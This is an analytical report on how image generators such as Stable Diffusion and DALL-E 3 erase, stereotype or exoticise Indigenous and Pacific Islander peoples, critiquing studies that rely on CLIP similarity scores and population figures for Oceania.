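# How text-to-image and chatbot outputs misrepresent Indigenous and Pacific Islander cultures

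## Terms, peoples and how the systems work

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, while chatbots answer a prompt in text. Both often misrepresent Indigenous and Pacific Islander peoples by putting them in stereotyped dress and settings, mixing up or inventing cultural objects, or leaving them out. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) got baseball caps when they asked for pictures of American people wearing caps, but feathered headgear when they asked for Indigenous American people wearing caps.

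The second result does not follow an instruction, and it also uses one style of headdress to represent every Indigenous nation in the United States. Researchers have different names for these two errors.

### Who the peoples are

No United Nations body has adopted an official definition of "indigenous". The UN factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* instead lists criteria, including continuity with the societies that lived in a place before colonists or settlers arrived, strong ties to the land, a distinct language and culture, and a non-dominant position in the wider society. The fundamental criterion is self-identification, with acceptance by the community. According to later United Nations figures, there are about 476 million Indigenous people in 90 countries, with some 5,000 cultures.

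"Pacific Islander" is a geographic and census label, and definitions vary by country. The Census Bureau's *Updates to Race/Ethnicity Standards for Our Nation* defines the American category "Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander" as people with origins in the original peoples of Hawaii, Guam, Samoa or other Pacific islands. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Tupu Ola Moui* (2025) lists that country's "Pacific peoples" as Samoans, Cook Islands Māori, Tongans, Niueans, Tokelauans, Fijians and some smaller groups. Figure.NZ's *Pacific people in New Zealand who can speak Niuean*, a table from the 2023 census, also includes Indigenous Australians. The Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024) calls the American categories "socio-political constructs", a description that also fits New Zealand's.

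Many people belong under both headings. Native Hawaiians are the Indigenous people of Hawaii, but American statistics count them with Pacific Islanders and not with American Indians and Alaska Natives. Māori are the Indigenous people of New Zealand and are also Polynesian, as Samoans and Tongans are, yet New Zealand counts them apart: 887,500 Māori in 2023 against 442,600 Pacific people, by EHINZ's *Ethnic profile*. (Cook Islands Māori are a separate people, and fall in the Pacific group.)

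Papua New Guinea's indigenous population is almost entirely Melanesian, according to Minority Rights Group's *World Directory of Minorities and Indigenous Peoples*, and forms the great majority of the country. Papua New Guineans therefore do not fit the criterion of a non-dominant position well. Researchers who study image generators still call them Indigenous, which is correct under the criterion of descent from the earlier inhabitants.

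A single label such as "Indigenous" or "Pacific Islander" covers many different peoples. Papua New Guinea has 840 living languages, more than a tenth of the world's total (Our World in Data, *Papua New Guinea has 840 living languages*, 2025). Australia has more than 250 Indigenous languages, each tied to a particular place and people (McMullan and Stasiuk, *How AI images are 'flattening' Indigenous cultures*, 2025). A prompt for "an Indigenous person" names none of these peoples. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that their own prompts have this problem, and that they lack the lived experience to tell which visual details belong to which group. Most of the research concerns Australia, New Zealand, Papua New Guinea and the United States, and hardly any of it covers peoples elsewhere, such as the Sámi of northern Europe or the Aymara of Bolivia.

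### Kinds of harm

The distinction between allocational and representational harm goes back to a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas and three co-authors. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to software that labels photographs. An allocational harm deprives people of a resource or an opportunity, as when a hiring program turns down Samoan applicants. A representational harm comes from how a group is depicted. If an image generator answers every request for "a Samoan man" with a rugby player, nobody loses a job, but the pictures can affect what viewers believe about Samoans, and so the standing of the whole group.

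The rugby players are a case of stereotyping, which means depicting members of a group through a few fixed traits, whatever the situation. Erasure means leaving a group, its present-day life or its history out of depictions where it belongs. A hundred pictures of "people in an Auckland street" with no Māori or Pacific people in them would erase both groups, even though the pictures showed nothing false about either. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of computing research, places erasure at the extreme end of under-representation. Erasure can also happen when the people are visible. Katzman and colleagues give the example of a system that tags a photograph of women suffragists marching as "people", "walking" and "street", which leaves out the history.

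Exoticism is the newest of these terms. *Do Generative AI Models Output Harm while Representing Non-Western Cultures* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2024) introduced it after focus groups in which Indian participants looked at pictures from Stable Diffusion. It means over-amplifying some features of a culture and making the result less accurate, so that those features appear even when the prompt asks for something else. When participants asked for "Indian women in Suits", the pictures still showed only women in sarees. This persistence separates exoticism from ordinary stereotyping, and a second prompt can test for it. If a prompt for a Samoan man at an office desk produces a man in a rugby jersey, that is exoticism. If he appears in a shirt instead, the jersey was only the system's default for vague prompts. By the same test, the feathered headgear shown in place of caps is also exoticism.

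Cultural flattening merges distinct peoples, languages or art styles into one generic look. McMullan and Stasiuk, academics at Murdoch University in Australia, saw a generator produce an elderly First Nations (Indigenous Australian) man in a traditional Papuan headdress, which comes from a different culture.

These terms overlap. When prompted for "Indian breakfast", Stable Diffusion put dishes from several regions on one plate, which Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues call cultural misappropriation. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) counts conflating two groups as erasure, which is reasonable, since what made each group distinct has disappeared. A separate word for conflation is still useful, because putting more Indigenous people into pictures would address their absence but would not fix the Papuan headdress. A remedy for one harm can also cause another. Katzman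 and colleagues note that removing the labels attached to a group can prevent demeaning mistakes but also erase the group.

### How a generator turns noise into a picture

Training starts from pictures with captions. Stable Diffusion, an open model from the company Stability AI, learned from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image–text pairs in English and more than 100 other languages, as Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, describe. The training program first compresses each picture into a smaller grid of numbers, x₀. It then mixes in random noise, ε:

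xₜ = √(1 − s) · x₀ + √s · ε

Here s is the share of noise, from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). A neural network receives the noisy version xₜ, the noise level and the caption, and predicts the added noise ε. The program measures the squared difference between the prediction and ε, adjusts the network to reduce it, and moves on to the next example.

The caption helps the network make its prediction. The network can work from visible outlines when the noise is light, but when it is heavy, the words are almost the only clue left. The prediction with the smallest average error is then whatever usually accompanies those words in the training set. If the caption includes the word "car", the network is likely to predict wheels. If it names a people, the network is likely to predict whatever the captioned photographs of that people mostly contain.

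To make a new picture, the system runs the process backwards:

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Stable Diffusion uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise. A number called the seed fixes the noise, so the same prompt with a new seed gives a different picture.
3. The network predicts the noise in the grid, guided by the encoded prompt. The program removes part of it and repeats, usually some dozens of times.
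4. A decoder expands the cleaned grid into pixels.

Most generators add a further push at step 3, known as guidance. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

prediction used = prediction without text + w × (prediction with text − prediction without text)

Setting w above 1 increases the prompt's effect on the picture. The generator then follows the prompt more closely, but its pictures vary less, and a trait that was merely common in the training pictures may become stronger.

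CLIP has one part for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length. OpenAI trained CLIP to make the lists for a picture and its own caption more similar, and the lists for mismatched pairs less similar, so a photograph of a canoe ends up with a list close to the one for the words "a canoe". This training does not require captions to be correct or respectful.

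Many video generators apply the same noise-removing process to a sequence of frames. Some newer image generators instead predict a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words.

### How a chatbot continues text

A chatbot's language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities come from training on a huge body of writing. Further training, partly on people's ratings of answers, turns the general text predictor into something that answers questions.

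The way a program picks each token can make its output more uniform than the text the model learned from. Suppose a story so far reads "Her Hawaiian grandmother taught her to", and the model gives "dance" a probability of 60% and "code" 40%. A program that always picks the most likely token writes "dance" every time. Most programs instead sample at random, with a setting called the temperature, T, that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At T = 0.5, the split becomes 0.36 to 0.16, or about 69% to 31%, so "code" appears less often even though the model's own probabilities have not changed.

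No step in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. An invented name for a ceremony and the real name can both be likely continuations, and where the training text contains little about a people, the chatbot may well produce the invented one. Many chatbots now search the web before answering and add the pages they find to the text they continue, so the answer depends on what the search finds.

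### Where a default can enter

A prompt never describes a whole picture. "A woman cooking" doesn't specify her skin color, her clothes or the kitchen, so the system has to fill them in. The default output is what a system produces when the prompt leaves a detail open and the user changes no settings. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image generators, some participants accepted that an ambiguous prompt needs a default, but they objected to the default always being Western. Participants suggested that models offer a range of results from different cultural settings.

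Such a default can come from the training data. If most photographs of Papua New Guineans on the web come from festivals, the network will learn to predict festival dress for them.

Captions are a separate problem, because a model can learn the wrong thing from a good photograph with a poor caption. McMullan and Stasiuk note that pictures of Indigenous Australian art, clothing or artefacts may not be labelled with the name of the language group when they reach a model, and without that name the model cannot tell the groups apart. Captions can also leave out that a person is Aboriginal. Someone captioning a photograph of an Aboriginal dancer in body paint will probably write "Aboriginal", but may well write just "accountant" for a photograph of an Aboriginal accountant. The second photograph then does not widen the range of images the model produces for the word "Aboriginal".

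The text encoder can fail to interpret a name before image generation begins. A rare word such as *pūtōrino*, a Māori flute, may reach the generator as fragments with no useful associations. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) documents this sort of failure with Indian subjects. Stable Diffusion 3 produced unrelated artefacts and scenes from a simple transliterated prompt, and boats floating down a river from a more descriptive one. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (Qadri, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) used focus groups with 36 people who knew Pakistan, India or Bangladesh well. It lists the failure to produce a cultural subject at all as a separate problem from dominant defaults and tropes.

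Some products use prompt revision, in which a language model expands the user's prompt before the image model receives it. For example, "a Hawaiian woman" might become "a Hawaiian woman with a flower garland on a beach at sunset". The image model would then draw the garland and beach because they were in the revised prompt. Unless researchers can read that prompt, they cannot tell which model introduced a stereotype.

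Filters also affect which pictures a model is trained on and which ones users see. LAION's compilers used CLIP to discard pairs in which caption and picture matched poorly, so a picture with a correct caption could be excluded if CLIP handled the caption's language badly. Stability AI trained further on pictures that a scoring program had rated as attractive. After a picture is generated, a safety filter can replace it with a black square. In focus groups run by Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, a participant noticed that "Indian God" produced bare torsos, while the system withheld the results for "Indian Goddess" as unsafe for work. A filter that classifies traditional dress as nudity would block pictures of a people who wear it, even if the model could depict them well.

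Outside researchers often have only the prompt and the picture, so they can't easily tell which of these stages caused a given error.

### Scoring how alike two pictures are

Nobody can compare thousands of pictures by eye, so several studies use CLIP similarity. The image half of CLIP turns each picture into a list of several hundred numbers, a vector, and the researchers calculate the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

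cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The length |a| is √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²). If a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the numerator is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the score is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96. Doubling a to (6, 8) leaves the score at 0.96, because the score depends only on direction. Vectors at right angles, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), have a score of 0.

To compare two sets of pictures, researchers average the similarity scores of pairs drawn from both sets. Ghosh and Caliskan made 50 pictures per prompt and compared every picture in one set with every picture in the other, which gives 2,500 scores. Pairs they judged by eye to be "very similar" mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.8, and "very dissimilar" ones below 0.28. These ranges do not apply to every study. To illustrate their own scale, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues show two pictures that differ in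 both dress and background, which score 0.37, and two that differ only in background, which score 0.91.

A high score means that CLIP gives the two sets similar vectors. For example, if pictures of "a person" score high against pictures of "a person from Europe", the default person looks European. If pictures of people from one country score high against each other even when the prompts name different activities, the activity has had little effect on the pictures.

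The score does not identify the shared feature, which could be clothing, skin, pose or lighting. It does not measure accuracy either, so two sets with the same wrong headdress would score very well. An average can also be misleading, since 0.6 may mean that every pair scored about 0.6, or that half scored 0.9 and half 0.3.

CLIP is biased, and a model that handles two peoples' dress poorly may rate it as more alike than members of those peoples would. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge the bias but respond that Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP anyway. This defence is only partial, because Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text half to process prompts, whereas the scores come from the image half. A flaw shared by the generator and the measure could also go undetected. Their visual checks are a better safeguard, but checking the dress and objects of a particular people requires someone who knows them.

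## A person from Oceania in Stable Diffusion

Ghosh and Caliskan, of the University of Washington, used CLIP similarity to examine whom Stable Diffusion shows when a prompt names only a continent or no place at all. Its images of "a person from Oceania" closely resembled its images of Australians and New Zealanders but bore little resemblance to its images of Papua New Guineans. They concluded that the generator erases the region's Indigenous peoples. Their study, presented in December 2023, was an early measurement of the problem. GeekWire covered it in *AI imaging software generates a gallery of stereotypes* (2023), reporting that Indigenous people "will hardly exist" in the results.

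The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, then the newest open version. Developers have since released several generations of image models, so the scores are not evidence about the generators most people use in 2026.

### Prompts, pictures and scores

Every prompt followed the pattern "a front-facing photo of a person from Oceania". Ghosh and Caliskan chose "a person from Asia" over "an Asian person" because the second phrase could refer to an ethnicity rather than a place. One prompt included neither a gender nor a place, and three included only a gender (man, woman, or person of nonbinary gender). Another 24 combined six continents with "person" and the three genders, and 108 did the same for 27 countries. They generated 50 pictures for each of the 136 prompts, or 6,800 in total.

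The researchers ran each prompt only once and did not fix the random seed. A fixed seed would have let others reproduce the pictures exactly, but the free web version of Stable Diffusion picks a new seed for each request, and the researchers wanted to see what its users would see. They published the pictures, so others can still check them.

For most continents, the study used the five most populous countries. For Oceania, it used only Australia, Papua New Guinea and New Zealand, which have over 91% of the population. Fiji, the next most populous, has less than 2%. This is a reasonable way to cover the most people with the fewest prompts. But no prompt named Fiji, Samoa, Tonga or any other small island state, so Papua New Guinea had to represent them all.

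Each score is the average over 2,500 pairs of pictures. The table gives the scores for Oceania, with gender held constant (for example, pictures of "a woman from Oceania" compared with pictures of "a woman from Australia").

| Compared with Oceania | Person | Man | Woman | Nonbinary person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| New Zealand | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
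| Papua New Guinea | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The researchers rated similarity by eye on a five-step scale, and their ratings closely followed the CLIP scores. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but they do not specify whether this measures agreement between two people or between people and the scores. They rated Australia and New Zealand "very similar" to Oceania. They rated Papua New Guinea "somewhat dissimilar" for persons and men, and "very dissimilar" for women and nonbinary people.

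Africa has the same pattern. Pictures of "a person from Africa" scored between 0.68 and 0.73 against Ethiopia, South Africa, Nigeria and Ghana, but only 0.30 against Egypt. The model seems to use one look for each continent, and countries whose people do not fit that look score about 0.3. This cultural flattening leaves out Egyptians in Africa and Papua New Guineans in Oceania.

Ghosh and Caliskan also conclude that Stable Diffusion has one uniform image of less privileged groups, including Papua New Guineans. They measured how similar the pictures for a single prompt were to one another, and report variances of 0.1 to 0.12 for people from Australia, New Zealand, the United States and three other Western countries, but below 0.01 for people from Papua New Guinea, Egypt, Bangladesh and Ethiopia. These are probably variances of the similarity scores, in which case a typical score was about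 0.3 from the average for Australians and less than 0.1 from it for Papua New Guineans. A low variance shows that all the pairs of pictures were about equally alike, but not how alike they were. The average score would show that, but the paper does not report it. In a University of Washington press release (2023), Caliskan gives a reason to expect uniformity: developers have little data about marginalised groups, and what they have is usually stereotyped.

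The results for Papua New Guinea are odd. "A person from Papua New Guinea" scores only 0.31 against a man, a woman or a nonbinary person from Papua New Guinea. Australia's score for person against man is 0.75, and no other country falls below 0.44. It is hard to see how pictures of Papua New Guineans could be nearly uniform yet so unlike other pictures of Papua New Guineans. The row may be a copying error, because it almost repeats the figures from a separate comparison between people of no stated nationality and Papua New Guineans. If the row is correct, a score of 0.31 against "a person from Oceania" means much less, because these pictures would score low against almost anything.

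### Who lives in Oceania

To support the charge of erasure, Ghosh and Caliskan state that Indigenous peoples "form a majority over descendants of colonizers" in Papua New Guinea and in Oceania overall. This is true of Papua New Guinea but not of Oceania. Australia alone has 59% of the region's people, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Oceania* (2024), and almost all Australians are non-Indigenous. The United Nations' *World Statistics Pocketbook 2025* (2025) gives these figures:

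| Part of Oceania | Population in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 32.2 million | 69% |
| Melanesia (including Papua New Guinea and Fiji) | 13.2 million | 28% |
| Polynesia (without New Zealand) | 0.7 million | 1.5% |
| Micronesia | 0.5 million | 1.1% |

The three island groups have 14.4 million people in total. Adding the 983,700 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Estimates of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians* (2023) and the 887,493 Māori in Stats NZ's *2023 Census national data* brings the total to about 16.3 million, or 35% of Oceania's population. Even that is too high, because it counts everyone in the islands as Indigenous, including Fiji's large Indian community and the French in New Caledonia.

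The claim could mean only that Indigenous people outnumber the descendants of colonisers, not everyone else combined. That is probably wrong too. About 9.6 million people in Australia and New Zealand are immigrants. Excluding them and Aboriginal, Torres Strait Islander and Māori people leaves 20.8 million, still well above the 16.3 million Indigenous people in the region. Some of the 20.8 million are the children of recent immigrants from Asia and elsewhere, but there would have to be more than 4 million of them to reverse the result. The claim does hold if Australia is left out, because Indigenous people then make up roughly three-quarters of the region's population.

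This weakens the argument from the ranking of countries. If a generator made 50 pictures of "a person from Oceania" in exact proportion to population, about 30 would show Australians. About 11 would show Papua New Guineans, since Papua New Guinea's latest census counted 10.2 million people, according to UNFPA's *10 million Population confirmed for Papua New Guinea* (2025). CLIP would presumably still rate the set as closer to Australia than to Papua New Guinea. A proportionate generator would therefore produce the same order of the three countries, so that order is not evidence of erasure.

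The *size* of the Papua New Guinean score is more informative, when compared with a baseline. Pictures of "a person", with no place named, also scored 0.31 against Papua New Guinea, the lowest score of any country, against 0.74 for Australia. So adding "from Oceania" to the prompt did not bring the pictures any closer to Papua New Guineans. If 11 of the 50 pictures had resembled Papua New Guineans, and those had scored 0.8 in their comparisons, the average would have been about 0.42:

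0.22 × 0.8 + 0.78 × 0.31 ≈ 0.42

The reported 0.31 suggests that the set contained few or no such pictures. But the calculation only works if pictures of Papua New Guineans score high against each other, and the odd row in the results puts that in doubt.

The paper also includes four randomly chosen pictures for each prompt. All four people generated for "a person from Oceania" have light skin, as do the four Australians and the four New Zealanders, while the four Papua New Guineans have dark skin. Four pictures are too few to show that Stable Diffusion underrepresents Indigenous people, because a generator that depicted them in proportion to their share of Oceania's population would still produce four non-Indigenous people in a row about one time in five.

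### Missing faces within one country

The argument for erasure is stronger within a single country, where the size of Australia's population does not affect the result. Ghosh and Caliskan saw no Indigenous people in the pictures of Americans, though they describe this erasure as "less verifiable" than the one in Oceania. They say more loosely that the pictures of Australians and New Zealanders strongly resemble the British colonisers of earlier decades. They do not report how many of the 50 Australians or 50 New Zealanders looked Indigenous.

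If a set of pictures shows no Indigenous people, the strength of that evidence depends on how many a fair set would contain. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people are 3.8% of Australians, so 50 Australians picked at random would include about two of them, with a 14% chance of including none (0.962⁵⁰). Their absence from one set of 50 is therefore weak evidence. But the study made four sets of Australians, one for each gender wording, and their absence from all 200 pictures would be far stronger evidence, because the chance of that is about 1 in 2,300. The same reasoning applies to the United States, where American Indians and Alaska Natives are also only a few percent of the population.

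New Zealand is a much better test because Māori are 17.8% of its population. A random sample of 50 residents would include about nine Māori on average, and the chance of it including none is about 1 in 18,000. Pacific peoples are another 8.9%, though some people belong to both groups. If the 50 New Zealanders in the study really all looked like British settlers, the model left out a large part of the country's population.

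These calculations treat each picture as a random draw from the population, which is not how an image generator works. Nobody expects its output to match a census exactly, but the calculations show which absences are too large to be due to chance.

A harder problem is that nobody can reliably tell a person's ancestry from a front-facing photograph, and many Aboriginal and Māori people have light skin. Ghosh and Caliskan recognise this elsewhere in the paper, where they describe faces as lighter- or darker-skinned and decline to sort them by race. But "no Indigenous people" is the same kind of judgement. Someone who looks for Indigenous Americans in a set of portraits has to rely on some idea of what they look like, which may itself be a stereotype. A generator could satisfy such a viewer by adding a feathered headdress to one picture in fifty, which would replace erasure with stereotyping.

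The finding still has value, since what viewers can recognise matters too. In the press release, Ghosh argues that an Indigenous person who looks at these pictures of Australians will not see their identity represented, and that this reinforces the idea of white settlers as more "Australian" than the people whose land it was. Others can test this claim because the pictures are public. Aboriginal and Māori viewers could go through the Australian and New Zealand sets and count the people they recognise as their own, which would be better evidence than any score in the paper.

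Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw dark-skinned Papua New Guineans when a prompt named their country, so the problem with "a person from Oceania" was the model's default output. Users who knew to name Papua New Guinea could get around it, but naming the country does not help a Māori user who types "a person from New Zealand".

### Whether CLIP produced the result

The scores may reflect CLIP's bias rather than what is in the pictures. Ghosh and Caliskan reply that Stable Diffusion relies on CLIP anyway, and that earlier researchers also used CLIP similarity to compare its pictures. They also report that their own inspection by eye agreed with the scores.

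The first reply is only a partial defence, and its premise is doubtful for this version of the model. With version 2.0, Stability AI replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same general design, so the number lists are the same only if the researchers also scored the pictures with OpenCLIP. The appeal to earlier research shows that the method is common, but not that it works.

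A later study suggests how CLIP can misjudge nationality. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, generated pictures of people from 206 countries doing everyday things and used CLIP to score how well each picture matched its prompt. None of the prompts mentioned traditional clothes, but CLIP slightly favoured the stereotype, giving pictures with traditional dress higher average scores. For the jogging prompt, these pictures averaged 34.08 (the cosine multiplied by 100) and the others 32.70. Across all five activities, the averages were 33.51 and 32.83, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

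Switching to another model would not have removed the problem. ALIGN, a model similar to CLIP, and GPT-4.1 mini, a newer OpenAI model that can grade images, also preferred traditional dress, and by a wider margin than CLIP. When Alsudais removed the country's name from the text, the preference reversed for those two models, so the name seems to have triggered it. CLIP's results without the name were inconsistent.

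Alsudais compared pictures with text, while Ghosh and Caliskan compared pictures with pictures, so the bias does not directly apply to their results. It might still have affected Ghosh and Caliskan's scores if the Papua New Guineans wore traditional dress, because CLIP could have weighted the difference in clothing more heavily than a human viewer would.

The inspection by eye is the convincing reply to the concern about CLIP's bias. That bias may well have widened or narrowed the gap between 0.77 and 0.31, but it is unlikely to have created the gap, since the difference is visible in the printed pictures. However, the inspection supports little beyond a difference in skin tone.

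### Nationality in other models

Two larger studies have looked at how generators depict nationalities, but neither repeats the Oceania test. *ViSAGe* (Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2024) covered 135 nationalities. It was published after Ghosh and Caliskan's study but used an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Annotators living in the United States looked at 15 pictures per nationality and marked which attributes they saw, choosing from known stereotypes of the group and random attributes. On average, the stereotypes were three times as likely to appear as the random attributes. The default pictures of every group leaned towards its stereotypes, and more strongly for groups from the Global South. Australians had the most stereotypes that a picture can show, with 63, while New Zealanders had 31. These are stereotypes of a nationality as a whole, so a picture of a typical white Australian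 could match many of them and still leave out Aboriginal people.

Alsudais used newer systems, DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (also known as Nano Banana Pro), and asked for pictures of people cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing soccer and working on a laptop. Of the 2,060 pictures, 28.4% showed traditional dress. The share was lower for Gemini (25.7%) than for DALL-E 3 (31.1%), but Gemini more often put people in clothes unsuitable for jogging or soccer (18.2% of those pictures, against 13.6% for DALL-E 3). Where those clothes are traditional dress, this is exoticism. Newer models therefore still link nationality to costume, though prompt revision may explain part of this in DALL-E 3.

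These prompts all named a country, so the results cannot show whether a newer model would still produce an image of a light-skinned Westerner when given the prompt "a person" or "a person from Oceania".

These results also reveal little about the Pacific. Alsudais took the countries from a World Bank list that includes states such as Fiji, Samoa and Tonga, but the regional results group them with China, Japan and Australia under "East Asia & Pacific". A high or low figure for that region could come almost entirely from Asia. Each country has only ten pictures, five from each model, too few to support a conclusion about Samoa alone. Alsudais also counted dress from a neighbouring country as traditional, so a Samoan man in Tongan dress would get the same label as one in Samoan dress, and the study could not detect the error.

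## What the word 'Indigenous' does to a prompt

Ghosh and Caliskan saw no Indigenous people in Stable Diffusion's pictures of Americans, so users who want to see Indigenous people have to ask for them. Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues tested such prompts on a later version of the model in the spring of 2025. Adding "Indigenous" did produce Indigenous people, but they wore traditional dress, ornaments and often feathered headgear, whether they were hiking, cooking or working. The pictures had gone from erasing Indigenous people to exoticizing them, which means exaggerating a few cultural features and making the portrayal less accurate.

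Similarity scores support the findings about whole countries, including Papua New Guinea, but the findings about Indigenous Americans and Indigenous Australians are based on the researchers' own interpretation of the images.

### Sixteen countries, with and without an activity

Prompts for the country comparison followed the template "Person from X country doing Y activity", such as "Person from Libya getting groceries". The activities were being at home, being at work, cooking, buying groceries, hiking, taking a flight, and playing tennis, golf or soccer. An appendix also lists clubbing, but the table of scores omits it. Ghosh and colleagues made 25 full-body pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion XL. They added only single pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they used through ChatGPT, because the free version could not produce images in bulk.

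For each country, the researchers also made a baseline set from the prompt "Person from X country", which names no activity, and measured the CLIP similarity between that set and each activity set. Both prompts name the same nationality, so any difference between the sets should come from the activity. Hiking normally changes a person's clothes, equipment and surroundings, which lowers the score. The score stays high if the hiker, the cook and the airline passenger all look like the baseline person. The researchers therefore read a high score as a sign that the person wears the same outfit whatever they are doing, which they treat as the mark of exoticism.

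These are the scores for three of the countries:

| Activity | USA | Australia | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiking | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Taking a flight | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Cooking | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| At home | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Buying groceries | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| Sports (average of three) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| At work | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| **Average** | **0.36** | **0.42** | **0.88** |

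The USA, the UK and Australia together averaged 0.40. The other 13 countries, all in Asia, Africa, Latin America or Oceania, averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 for Colombia to 0.88 for Papua New Guinea. The two groups' scores for individual activities hardly overlap. The highest Western score is 0.52, for Australians cooking, and only two of the other group's 91 scores are lower (Colombians taking a flight and playing sports).

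The images were consistent with the scores. They showed Americans and Britons playing golf in polo shirts, cooking in aprons and going to work in office clothes, while Mexicans wore sombreros to play soccer, cook and work.

The researchers picked the 13 countries partly because earlier studies had found bias against them, and the three Western ones because generators were known to handle them well. The gap between 0.40 and 0.74 is real for these countries, but 0.74 is not an estimate for the developing world as a whole.

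### The pictures of Papua New Guineans

Most of the Papua New Guineans were shirtless and wore colourful face paint and ornaments. The printed examples show them like this cooking, buying groceries, at work, at home and on a flight, and DALL-E 3 produced a soccer player in the same style. The paper's introduction describes feathered headgear in these pictures, but its results section reports that the researchers did not see the feathered headdresses that the 2023 study had found.

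The passenger is the most convincing example, because hardly anyone boards a plane shirtless and in face paint. Being at home has the highest score in the table, 0.93, but is weaker evidence, since "at home" implies little about what a person is wearing or doing. The activity did have some effect. Sports had the lowest score, 0.73, presumably because a ball, a racket or a playing field changed the pictures somewhat.

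A country can score high even if the clothes in its pictures are accurate. Sudan averaged 0.81, with white robes and turbans appearing repeatedly. The researchers accept that this dress is common in Sudan, because of heat and religion, and object only that Sudanese people wear other things too. A generator that showed a Sudanese man in a robe at home, at the market and at work could be right about many Sudanese men. Showing people from Papua New Guinea in face paint and ornaments in all those settings would be wrong, because they wear them for ceremonies and festivals, not for everyday activities.

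### What else could raise the score

A country's score also depends on how much its baseline pictures vary. Suppose, with invented figures, that the American baseline pictures score 0.44 against one another and the American hikers score 0.37 against the baseline, while the figures for Papua New Guinea are 0.98 and 0.91. Hiking would lower the score by 0.07 in both countries, so the whole gap between them would come from the baseline pictures of Papua New Guineans looking more alike, which would be stereotyping but not exoticism.

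Ghosh and colleagues do not report how similar the baseline pictures were, so readers cannot check this. They also generated a second set of baselines, of people doing each activity with no country named, but their table has no scores for it. Comparing pictures of Papua New Guinean hikers with pictures of hikers from no named country would show more directly whether the model had left out the hiking. That comparison would still be imperfect, because the model's default hiker probably looks Western.

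A high score could also come from something other than clothes, such as the same face, pose or green background in every picture of a Papua New Guinean. The researchers looked for misleadingly low scores between similar clothes in different colours and found none. They do not report looking for high scores caused by faces or scenery. Two Papua New Guineans who differ only in background score 0.91, which suggests that scenery matters little, but that is a single pair. Cropping the pictures to the clothes before scoring them would be a better test.

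The number of pictures is unclear too. The main text gives 25 per prompt, but the appendix describes 480 prompts (16 countries, 10 activities, and "person", "man" or "woman"), each run twice, for 960 pictures in total. That would leave only six pictures for each activity in each country, but chance would not put all of the other 13 countries above all three Western ones.

These problems cast more doubt on the size of the gap than on its existence, because the face paint on the airline passenger is visible without any scoring. The scores support the claim that activities changed the Western pictures more, but a score twice as high doesn't mean that a country is exoticised twice as much.

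### Caps, desks and a parliament

The low averages for the USA and Australia say nothing about Indigenous people in those countries, because the prompts behind them did not mention any. Ghosh and colleagues therefore added the word "Indigenous", again with 25 pictures per prompt, and compared the results with what the same prompts gave without it:

| Prompt | Without "Indigenous" | With "Indigenous" |
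|---|---|---|
| Americans wearing caps | Baseball caps | Feathered headgear |
| Americans in Parliament | Seated in an official chamber | Gathered around a fire |
| Australians socialising | In an apartment | Outdoors, on the ground |
| Americans or Australians at work | At desks, with paper or computers | In rural settings, with sticks or twigs |

The paper gives no similarity scores for these pictures. Its appendix has scores only for the 16 countries, though the same method would have worked here by comparing pictures of an "Indigenous American person" with pictures of an "Indigenous American person hiking".

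The prompt for caps is the best test in the study because it distinguishes exoticism from a default. If the headdress were only a default, naming other headgear would have removed it, but the feathers stayed. The model produced baseball caps from the matching prompt without "Indigenous", so it could make them and failed only when the prompt combined that word with caps.

The parliament prompt works similarly because it specifies the place. The United States has a Congress rather than a parliament, but the plain prompt still produced an official chamber. Adding "Indigenous" doesn't make a fire a reasonable interpretation, because Native Americans have sat in Congress since the nineteenth century and the Navajo Nation Council has its own chamber.

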